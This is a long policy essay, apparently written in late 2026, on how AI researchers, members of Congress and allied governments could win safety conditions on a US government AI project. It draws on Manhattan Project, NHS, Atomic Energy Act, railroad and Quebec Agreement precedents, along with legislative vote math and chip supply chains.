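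The scientists who built the atomic bomb tried several ways of influencing its use. Leo Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in Britain. He had also worked on reactor designs with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University before the Army took over the research, so he had a claim to inventions that the Manhattan Project was using. In 1943 he tried to use that claim to gain a larger voice for scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, distrusted him and had earlier wanted to intern him as an enemy alien. In December Szilard signed over his rights for about $15,400, roughly his unpaid time and legal costs, and got no say in policy. His patents gave him little leverage because the government could use the inventions before settling what it owed him.

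James Franck bargained earlier, when he joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory in 1942 on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven, including Szilard. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan, and warned of an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see the secretary of war, so he left it with an aide. A few days later, four senior scientists advising the government wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's condition gave him a right to be heard but did not require officials to change their plans.

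In July Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Robert Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Groves held on to it until August 1, and Truman almost certainly never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The signers had more support among their colleagues than their number suggests. When the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that month, only 15% favored using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. But even a mass resignation would probably have changed nothing that summer. The petition was dated July 17, the day after the first successful test, and by then the plutonium reactors that Chicago's scientists had helped to design were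 running without them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb program. He is the only scientist known to have quit on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade them to follow. Rotblat later recalled that some had stayed out of scientific curiosity, others in the hope of saving American lives, and others because they feared for their careers.

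### How British doctors won lasting terms

British doctors had a much stronger position three years later. In 1946 Parliament passed the law creating the National Health Service, which was due to open on July 5, 1948. The law let Aneurin Bevan, the health minister, take over the hospitals, but it did not require doctors to join the service. The service could not run without them, and Bevan could not train replacements in time.

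Family doctors feared that Bevan would make them salaried employees of the state. In a British Medical Association ballot in February 1948, 40,814 doctors disapproved of the act and 4,735 approved. Before the vote, the association had said it would advise doctors to stay out if about 13,000 family doctors voted against joining, and more than 17,000 did. Doctors who voted to refuse therefore knew the boycott would go ahead only if thousands of others voted the same way.

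Bevan had already won over many hospital specialists by letting them keep private patients and offering extra pay for distinction. He reportedly said later that he had stuffed their mouths with gold. On April 7 he promised family doctors he would change the law so that no minister could introduce a full-time salaried service without a new act of Parliament. He also dropped his plan to pay every family doctor a fixed salary as part of their income, keeping it only for new doctors in their first years and for those who chose it.

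In a second ballot that spring, 25,842 doctors still disapproved of the act and 14,620 approved. But only about 9,600 family doctors now voted against joining, and the association told its members to take part. The service would pay doctors for each patient on their list, so a doctor who stayed out could also lose patients to a neighbor who joined. Bevan refused some of the doctors' demands, including that they regain the right to sell their practices.

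Parliament put the promise into law in 1949, and most family practices are still independent businesses under contract to the health service. A later minister would have to win an open vote to break the bargain. The state also needed the doctors as much after the health service began as it had before. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such law to protect them, and by the time they organized, they had already supplied what the government needed.

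AI researchers should be careful with the comparison. The doctors asked mainly for control over their own working lives, which Bevan could grant without giving up the health service he wanted. A rule that stopped a government from training a more powerful model would limit the project's purpose.

### Clearances, pay and patriotism

A secret state project would also give its managers more power over the staff. Its researchers would need security clearances, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. Officials can end a career by withdrawing a clearance, without showing that the person did the job badly. A researcher who resigned in protest could go to prison for revealing their reasons if those were classified.

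If the researchers became federal employees, they would lose the right to strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers in 1981 for striking despite the ban on strikes by federal employees. Researchers who want to bargain together therefore have a strong reason to do so while they still work for private companies.

Clearances can also help those who hold them. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not easily get one, so a secret project would have fewer people to replace anyone who left. OpenAI wanted researchers with clearances to track how the Pentagon used its models and advise on the risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). These researchers could notice a broken condition, but they would need a lawful channel to report it.

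High pay discourages refusal, especially when much of it is in shares that employees lose if they leave. Lovely describes how DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. But people who have made a fortune can afford to resign, and a state project that paid ordinary civil service salaries would lose many of them even if nobody resigned in protest. It would probably have to employ them through contractors.

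Patriotism may do more than anything else to keep researchers from refusing. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and Hassabis has defended cooperation with governments by saying that democratic values are no longer certain to win. Researchers who believe that China is close behind may see a strike as helping a dictatorship. Turner answers that a company could supply missile defense and other legitimate uses while refusing autonomous targeting without human control. Staff who ask for specific limits like this one are much harder to accuse of disloyalty than staff who reject all military work. Patriotism can also be a lasting motive, since nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat that had brought many of them there was gone.

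### Is AI workers' power near its peak?

Lovely argued in May 2026 that researchers should use their power soon because they are working to make themselves replaceable. Labs cannot yet train better models without them, but once AI systems can do all of AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive staff with chips. Lovely expected this to happen after the end of 2026. DeepMind's organizers similarly told Steinhorn that staff should unionize before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

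Automation has moved quickly. In early 2025 METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools. Lovely notes that later work found the tools were speeding programmers up significantly. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said they used Claude for about 60% of their work, but most said they could hand over no more than a fifth of it completely. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of the research.

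The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how well a lab could manage without its staff. People still choose which research directions get scarce computing power, notice when a promising result is wrong, and decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Brookings' *Researchers United?* reports one technologist's guess, passed on by a venture capitalist, that perhaps 100 people in the world had known how to make a state-of-the-art model. It says the number has since grown.

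The labs' behavior suggests that such people are still scarce. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, though her account relies largely on union supporters. Pichai tried to keep Dean from leaving. In August, after several prominent departures and model delays, insiders told Fortune (2026) that they wondered whether Google had lost its way.

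Partial automation can increase the leverage of the staff who remain. Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours of human work, and AI now does everything except 10 hours of human judgment. If the staff withhold 10 hours of work, they now hold up a whole project instead of a tenth of one. The lab also needs fewer people, so a smaller group could stop its work. A smaller group might find it easier to agree, but it would also be easier for managers to buy off.

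This leverage would disappear quickly if AI learned to do the last 10 hours nearly as well as the researchers. The lab would then lose only the difference in quality between their judgment and the AI's. Lovely is therefore probably right that employees' power will decline, but it will not peak at the same time for everyone. Ordinary software engineers at Google may have peaked between Maven and the 2026 letters, while the few people who direct large teams of AI systems may still be gaining power.

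## Congress: votes the executive cannot do without

Members of Congress have leverage over a state AI project only when the executive needs their votes for new legal powers, money, or the renewal of a power that is about to expire. A president who already has enough authority and money can ignore them unless they pass a law over the president's objection, which is far harder than withholding votes.

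In the Congress that meets in January 2027, any 41 senators could block a bill giving the president new powers over AI labs. Removing a power the president already has and wants to keep could take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lawmakers who want safety conditions therefore have much more bargaining power when the president needs a bill.

### Finding the pivotal vote

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why American presidents and majority parties so often fail to change the law. If all 100 senators were lined up by how much they like a bill, with its keenest supporter first, the 51st would cast the pivotal vote, the one that decides whether the bill passes, because an ordinary bill needs a majority. If opponents filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, it takes 60 senators to stop them, so the 60th becomes pivotal. Overriding a veto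 takes two-thirds of each chamber, which makes the 67th senator and the 290th representative pivotal.

Democrats have won 260 House seats, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans have 173, and Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Republicans will have 44 seats and Democrats 56, counting two independents who caucus with them.

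The table shows how many votes each side would need from the other party if all its own members agreed and everyone voted. The House ranges depend on the runoffs.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats needed for a bill the president wants | Republicans needed for a bill the president opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | 51 senators, 218 representatives | 7 senators, 43–45 representatives | None |
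| Ending a filibuster | 60 senators | 16 senators | 4 senators |
| Overriding a veto | 67 senators, 290 representatives | Does not arise | 11 senators, 28–30 representatives |

If Trump asked for a law that let him requisition AI labs, and every Republican senator supported it, the pivotal vote would belong to the sixteenth most willing Democrat. That senator could not ask for much alone, because the seventeenth might ask for only slightly more. If the sixteenth would settle for a condition that lowers the state's payoff by 12, and the seventeenth for one that lowers it by 15, the sixteenth cannot get a condition that lowers it by more than 15, however valuable the new power is to the president. A bloc of 41 Democrats could ask for far more, since no other senators could replace them. Casey Burgat, a former congressional researcher, makes a similar point in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats.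 Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026), saying that influence in the new Senate will move "from individual holdouts to groups of them".

A bill that Democrats wrote to limit the president's use of AI would need four Republican senators to reach a vote. Sarah Binder, who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill written to win those four might attract a dozen or more, because few senators hold positions between the two parties. A dozen would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but an override in the House would also need about 30 Republicans. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought such coalitions were no longer inconceivable, especially for proposals that return authority from the president to Congress.

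### Why an expiring law is so useful

In Krehbiel's model, a bill passes only if the pivotal members prefer it to whatever happens without it. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0, no limits on the state's AI work, to 10, the strictest limits, and each politician prefers policies closer to their own position. In this invented example, existing law is at 3, the president is at 1, the median senator is at 6, and the senator whose vote decides a veto override is at 3.5.

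The majority wants strong limits and would move the law from 3 to 6, but the president would veto that bill. The senator at 3.5 would uphold the veto because 3 is much closer to 3.5 than 6 is. That senator would support an override only for a bill below 4, so the majority gets very weak limits.

Now suppose the law is about to expire, and without it the state would lose so much power that policy would move to 8. The president would rather sign a renewal at 6 than let the law lapse. If 60 senators also prefer 6 to 8, the majority gets the limits it wanted, even though the president and senators are the same as before.

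### Defense bills and spending limits

The annual defense authorization sets policy for the Pentagon, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members therefore try to attach provisions that might never pass alone. The fiscal 2025 act declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That is close to a safety condition, but it is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

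The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If two supporters had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie. Two Republicans who cared enough about military AI could therefore have asked for a lot in return for their votes. In the new House, Democratic leaders could lose more than 40 of their own members and still win, so two Democrats will not have that power.

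By October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) still listed the authorization among the bills Congress had to pass in the coming weeks. Other groups were competing to add provisions to it. Banks and utilities, for example, wanted it to renew a law on sharing cyber threat information, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

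A threat to block the authorization has limits, because separate appropriations acts provide most of the money. Those acts give Congress a more direct tool, because they can bar spending on a particular activity, such as training a model above a certain size before an independent board has approved it. The president can reject that restriction only by vetoing the whole bill.

In 2003, Congress used this power against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search huge collections of records for signs of terrorism. Many members feared it would be turned on ordinary Americans, so Congress cut off its funding by name. But the public ban did much less than most voters would have assumed. A classified annex let work continue on some of the program's tools for foreign intelligence, and reporters later found that parts of the program had moved to the NSA.

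Funding deadlines can also give lawmakers leverage. In early September, Trump signed a stopgap bill that funded the government into December (Williams 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The version that went before the House would have stopped the White House from blocking certain grants to places that had voted against Trump (Williams 2026, *House to vote on short-term government funding bill*). Members could attach an AI condition to a stopgap in the same way.

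Senator James Lankford, a Republican, has proposed automatic stopgaps to prevent shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators ponder alternatives to annual shutdown threats* (2026). They would spare the public a lot of disruption, but would also improve the executive's fallback, because a missed deadline would mean continued funding instead of a shutdown.

Even without that change, a shutdown might not stop a state AI project. During the 43-day shutdown in fall 2025, the administration paid soldiers with unspent Pentagon research money. Congress had also given the Pentagon about $150 billion to spend until 2029 in a 2025 budget law, which it passed through reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that avoids the filibuster. Long stopgap funding bills do more harm to projects that have not begun, because they usually forbid new programs. The military spent the whole of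 fiscal 2025 under one, for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Lawmakers therefore have more power over a project's first budget than over later ones.

### Confirming officials and demanding answers

The Senate majority can reject nominees without the House's agreement or the president's signature. Burgat called this "the number one thing that is unilaterally in Democrats' control". If a government AI project needed a new director, Democrats could refuse to confirm any nominee who did not promise to set up an independent safety board or report serious incidents to Congress.

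The best precedent comes from the Watergate scandal. In 1973 senators would not confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general until he agreed to appoint a special prosecutor with guarantees of independence. That October President Nixon ordered Richardson to fire the prosecutor, Archibald Cox. Richardson kept his word and resigned, but the promise the senators had won from him did not bind whoever took over his duties. His deputy also refused to fire Cox, and the next official in line fired him the same evening.

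A president can also avoid confirmation by using acting officials or White House advisers. The four members of the Super Intelligence Force named in October already held government posts, so Trump did not need the Senate's approval to put them in charge of AI policy.

Senators can also link a nomination to a separate bill. In June 2026, opposition from both parties to Trump's choice to lead the intelligence agencies derailed an effort to extend a major surveillance power. Senators warned that the power might expire that week (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026, *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*). Surveillance reform was still on Congress's agenda in November. The episode suggests that senators will risk even an intelligence program when they distrust the person who would run it.

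From January, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's approval. They could demand the unpublished framework that AI companies and the White House agreed to in August, or the full contracts for classified work. The administration might fight the subpoenas in court for months. Still, knowing what the government has already promised and received would make it easier to decide which conditions to ask for.

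### Renewing the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other work, needs regular renewal by Congress. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. After the act lapsed in October and November 2025, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The next stopgap extended it to December 11.

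Democrats tried to use the renewal to protect AI companies. In March 2026, soon after the ban on Anthropic, Representative Sam Liccardo of California offered an amendment in the House Financial Services Committee. The amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

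Warren Davidson, the Ohio Republican who had introduced the renewal bill, objected that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not "jam it into this amendment". The chairman, French Hill, argued that the act was for managing scarcity and worried about "undercutting all government authority". Both said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI. Hegseth's threat a few weeks earlier to use the same act against Anthropic weakened their argument about what the act should cover.

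The committee approved the renewal bill by 41 votes to none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Democrats could not have stopped it there, but the unanimous vote showed officials that no Democrat on the committee would oppose renewal over AI. The bill would extend the act for five years and limit the government's power under the act to buy shares in companies. It is one of the few 2026 bills to restrict state ownership with support from both parties.

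Members have proposed other versions. In June Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, filed an amendment to the defense authorization that would simply extend the act to September 2031, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A more ambitious amendment, also filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would stop the president from controlling the civilian market in any material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. If AI chips counted as a material, that would limit how long the president could ration them. A third proposal, H.R. 8053, which had not left committee by May, would add a subcommittee on emerging technology to the body that coordinates use of the act.

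A five-year renewal would remove this leverage until 2031. Members who want AI conditions should prefer a short extension into 2027, when a Democrat will chair the committee that rejected Liccardo's amendment. Republicans have the opposite incentive, to pass a long renewal before January, but the 47 Democrats in the current Senate are enough to filibuster one.

Members can probably win reporting duties or a ban on retaliation in exchange for renewing the Defense Production Act, but a president would be more likely to let the act lapse than accept a board that could stop training runs. Officials clearly value the act. Trump used it in June 2026 to deal with limited production capacity and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, and Haynes Boone expected Congress to renew it after the 2025 lapse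 because officials and lawmakers widely regard it as critical. But the executive has managed without it before. The 1990–91 lapse lasted through the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on other laws to get priority for military orders.

### Public ownership and the veto

Sanders's bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies has better prospects in a Democratic Congress than it had in June. Because the bill is a tax, its supporters might be able to use reconciliation to avoid a filibuster. They would still have to persuade Democrats from conservative states, and Trump could veto the bill. Binder told Stevenson that for the next two years reconciliation was likely to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool".

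Every bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, including Sanders's. Members can reintroduce the same text, but they will have to restart the committee work.

### How scientists won civilian control of atomic energy

The scientists who had failed to influence the use of the atomic bomb in July 1945 had more success a few months later, because the government now needed Congress to pass a law. The Army had run the Manhattan Project on wartime powers that would not last long in peacetime.

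On October 3 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have given a part-time commission sweeping control over nuclear research, let serving officers hold its top posts, and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee. He held one day of hearings, with witnesses who supported the bill, and tried to move it quickly to a vote.

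Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected to the bill and to the rush to pass it. They set up associations, traveled to Washington, talked to reporters and taught members of Congress basic nuclear physics. May reopened the hearings for a day, and Leo Szilard testified against the bill. In November the associations formed a federation, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. The scientists had far more influence than their numbers would suggest, because almost everyone else who could explain the subject to lawmakers spoke for the Army.

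Delay in the Senate helped them. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, held up the bill, and the Senate created a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. President Truman, who had at first supported the May–Johnson bill, backed away from it. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill to put atomic energy under five full-time civilian commissioners, and Truman publicly endorsed civilian control early in 1946.

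In February, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators became much more worried about secrecy, and in March McMahon's committee adopted an amendment by Vandenberg over McMahon's lone objection. The amendment provided for a military board that could review any of the commission's work the board considered relevant to defense. Scientists and civic groups protested, and the committee received many letters. Vandenberg agreed to narrower wording, under which a Military Liaison Committee would advise on military uses of atomic energy and could take disagreements to the president through the service secretaries.

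The Senate passed the bill without opposition in June. The House tried to give the military a larger role, but negotiators from the two chambers removed most of its changes, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Congress also created an 18-member joint committee, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

The secrecy rules were harsh even though civilians would administer them. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons or producing nuclear fuel. It was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government, unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI investigated the commission's employees.

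The scientists won civilian leadership but few limits on what those leaders could do, and the civilian commission went on to build a vast nuclear arsenal. AI researchers who lobby only for civilian leadership of a state project could get a similar result, with civilian managers who train dangerous models quickly and keep the test results secret. They would do better to ask for specific limits as well, before a spying scandal turns lawmakers' attention to security.

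### The railroads, 1917–1920

In December 1917, with wartime freight backing up at eastern ports, President Wilson took control of most of the country's railroads. A 1916 law let the president take over transportation in wartime, so he could begin without a vote in Congress. But the owners had a constitutional right to compensation, and he needed Congress to vote for the money to pay them.

The Federal Control Act of March 1918 offered each railroad company a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government would return the property in roughly the same condition as it had found it. Congress added $500 million for running and improving the railroads.

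The administration's draft let federal control of the railroads continue after the war until Congress ordered otherwise. Congress instead required the government to give up control within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification. It also wrote into the act that this was an emergency measure and did not settle who should own the railroads in future.

That change mattered when some people wanted the government to keep the railroads. In December 1918 William McAdoo, who ran them for the government, asked Congress for another five years, and the railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress passed neither proposal, and Wilson returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920. The 21-month limit had never begun to run, because the Senate had refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles. But the act still made return the expected outcome, which left supporters of public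 control with the harder task of passing a bill.

A president who seized an AI lab under an existing power might likewise need Congress to fund the takeover, and members could then insist on a date for returning the lab. Because officials could keep copies of the model weights, an AI version of the act would also need to specify who could inspect government computers after the lab was returned.

### How a president can avoid the vote

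Secrecy is one way around Congress. The Army paid for much of the Manhattan Project from accounts with vague names, and most members who voted for the money did not know what it was for. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, explained the project to three leaders of the House, who agreed to get its funding through without open debate. Senate leaders later had a similar briefing. Congress still voted on the money, but almost none of its members knew enough to ask for conditions.

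Current law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about its most secret programs. For the most sensitive of these, the defense secretary can limit the details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. Those members can object in private or try to cut the funding, but they cannot consult outside scientists or rally their colleagues. A large AI project would be harder to hide than a new spy satellite because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. But the Pentagon could disguise part of it as an ordinary purchase of cloud computing.

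Emergency powers offer another way around Congress. In early 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he had requested. He declared a national emergency and moved billions more from military accounts. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, well short of two-thirds. Congress had written the 1976 emergency law so that it could end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision ruled that out. The Court's 2026 tariff decision shows that judges will sometimes read emergency statutes narrowly, but an AI project could make a lot of progress before a court rules.

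A president can often avoid a vote in Congress without relying on secrecy or an emergency. The Pentagon signed its AI contracts under ordinary purchasing powers, and the government bought shares in dozens of companies without asking Congress to approve each one. A gradual takeover through such contracts and share purchases might never require Congress to vote on the project as a whole.

Congress could create such a vote by forbidding any agency to pay for a frontier training run unless lawmakers had approved it in a separate, public line of the budget. A president who opposed this limit would veto it as a stand-alone bill, so it would have the best chance of becoming law as part of a bill the president badly needed, such as the first large appropriation for the project's data centers.

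## Allied governments: supplies, consent and membership

Much of the supply chain for American AI runs through countries that Washington cannot command. Their governments can offer a US government AI project supplies such as chips, chipmaking machines and sites for data centers. They can give or refuse consent, for example to shared export controls on China. They can also join the project as members, bringing money and researchers. An ally could ask for a safety condition in return for any of these, but Washington can do its allies serious harm if it dislikes the request.

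### What allies supply

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. ASML depends on mirrors and lasers from German companies. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits.

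Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A supplier's leverage depends on how soon a cutoff would hurt the project and how long the United States would need to replace the input. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar factories and machines have taken to build.

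| Input | Main suppliers | When a cutoff would start to hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German parts | One to two years for new machines, weeks or months for spare parts and servicing | Ten years or more |
| Advanced AI chips | Taiwan | A few months | Four to six years for most of the supply |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | A few months | Three to five years |
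| Chipmaking chemicals | Japan | A few months | Two to five years |
| Data-center sites | Canada, France, Scandinavia | When the project outgrows its American sites | One to three years |

ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines for mass production until about 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The first Nvidia AI wafers made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Micron, the American memory maker, broke ground on a plant in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first output in 2027. Data centers are much quicker to build. In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into one of the world's largest AI training sites in about four months.

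The Netherlands seems to have the most leverage of any supplier over a long project, because the United States would need a decade or more to replace ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. But chip factories can keep running without new machines, so officials who expected to reach AGI within two years could ignore a threat to withhold next year's deliveries. They would have to take a refusal to service existing machines much more seriously. Taiwan has more leverage over a short project because labs buy new chips all the time, although a government could still train large models on the millions of chips already in American data centers.

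Threatening a customer also encourages it to find other suppliers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, and the government and chipmakers spent heavily on alternatives. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its customers depended on it less.

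### What Washington could do in return

ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. The Dutch government could stop the finished machines from leaving the Netherlands, but the US government could stop the light sources from getting there. Taiwanese and South Korean factories also rely on American machines and design software.

The United States claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. In 2020 it used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In December 2024 it extended similar controls to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own export controls.

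Washington can also restrict exports of finished AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely while capping sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but a later government could introduce a similar rule and move an uncooperative ally to the restricted group, which would limit the ally's access to chips that its own companies had helped to make.

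The most powerful American threat is to withdraw security guarantees. Belfield notes that East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defense against China, and doubts that they could defend themselves or rely on Britain and France instead. The threat is more believable against South Korea than against Taiwan. If the United States abandoned Taiwan, it might lose TSMC's factories to an invasion, which would hurt the AI project far more than the safety condition would. It could withdraw some of its roughly 28,500 troops from South Korea with much less risk to its chip supply.

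The United States also needs allied consent for its export controls on China to work. After it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to add controls, which took effect in 2023. Without them, ASML and Tokyo Electron could have replaced much of the restricted American equipment. Dutch and Japanese officials have to keep refusing licenses for the controls to hold. But an ally that wanted safer AI development would find it hard to threaten to sell to China, since a faster Chinese program would give Washington another reason to rush.

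### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a formal right to refuse American use of atomic weapons. It gained this right late, when it had little left to offer, and held it for less than four and a half years.

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. A British government committee concluded that July that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. American research was progressing slowly, and the British findings helped persuade President Roosevelt to expand the US program in October. He wrote to Winston Churchill proposing a coordinated or even joint effort, but Churchill did not reply until December. British officials worried about American security and let the two programs stay separate.

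By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British in atomic bomb research. On July 30 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to contribute to a merger of the two projects. Roosevelt's science advisers had already decided that they could manage without British help. In December Roosevelt agreed to restrict what the Americans shared, and the British learned of the new policy in January 1943. In retaliation they stopped sending scientists to America, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

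Churchill complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, on February 16 and asked on February 27 for cooperation to resume, according to the US State Department's *List of papers*. Britain's fallback was poor. Its officials estimated that a separate project would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe. They advised trying again for a deal.

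Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943, to pool "British and American brains and resources" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed that neither would use it against anyone else, or pass information about it to others, without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide how far it could exploit atomic energy commercially after the war.

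The Americans still wanted a few British physicists, above all James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. But Roosevelt's wish to keep his word to Churchill probably mattered more than British leverage. His advisers also conceded little on sharing information. According to a US State Department summary of the agreement, "ad hoc arrangements" would govern what the two countries shared about large plants. General Groves used such loose wording to keep British scientists out of much of the project.

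Britain used its right of consent once. On July 4, 1945, its representative on the joint policy committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, without asking for a warning or a demonstration first. Churchill wanted the bomb for Britain after the war and had never intended the clause to restrain the Americans.

The agreement soon broke down. In September 1944 Roosevelt had promised Churchill in writing that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. He died in April 1945, and officials could not find the American copy, which someone had misfiled among naval papers. Congress knew nothing of either deal when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off nearly all sharing with Britain. Members of Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the British veto in May 1947 and were furious. Leading senators linked the issue to American aid, which Britain badly needed.

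On January 7, 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent in exchange for limited information on agreed subjects. The Americans also got all the uranium mined in the Congo for two years. If a condition lasts only while breaking it would do too much harm to the government that broke it, that right had little chance of surviving. British scientists had already shared what they knew, and because the agreement was secret, hardly anyone in Washington would have objected if a president had ignored it.

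Britain regained some influence by becoming better able to manage without American help and by supplying something the Americans continued to need. It tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. American bombers also used British airfields. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using those bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". The wording is vague, but Britain could withdraw the bases, unlike the information its physicists had given the Americans in 1941. A country that hosts part of an AI project's computing power would be in a similar position.

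### What Belgium asked for its uranium

The Manhattan Project repeatedly needed uranium from Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the richest ore then known, at the Shinkolobwe mine. Edgar Sengier, who ran the mining company, had shipped more than 1,000 tons of the ore to New York in 1940. He sold it to the US Army in 1942, and the Army then wanted the rest of the ore.

In September 1944 the Belgian government gave the United States and Britain first refusal on the Congo's uranium for ten years. In return it got payment and a promise that Belgium could share, on equitable terms, in any commercial use of energy from the ore. It did not ask for a say in how the two countries used their bombs. The Congolese who dug the ore had no part in the negotiations.

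The 1946 act barred the United States from sharing the technology, which made the promise hard to keep. But the Americans still needed the ore, and Belgian governments kept pressing. They won an export tax on the ore in 1951 and an agreement in 1955 that gave Belgium access to American reactor technology. Belgium waited more than a decade for what it had been promised, but unlike Britain, it still had something to sell throughout the negotiations.

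### How Intelsat reduced American control

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. America's allies had little technology to offer in the early 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they could not build one, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But in 1963 they set up a joint conference to negotiate with the Americans as a group.

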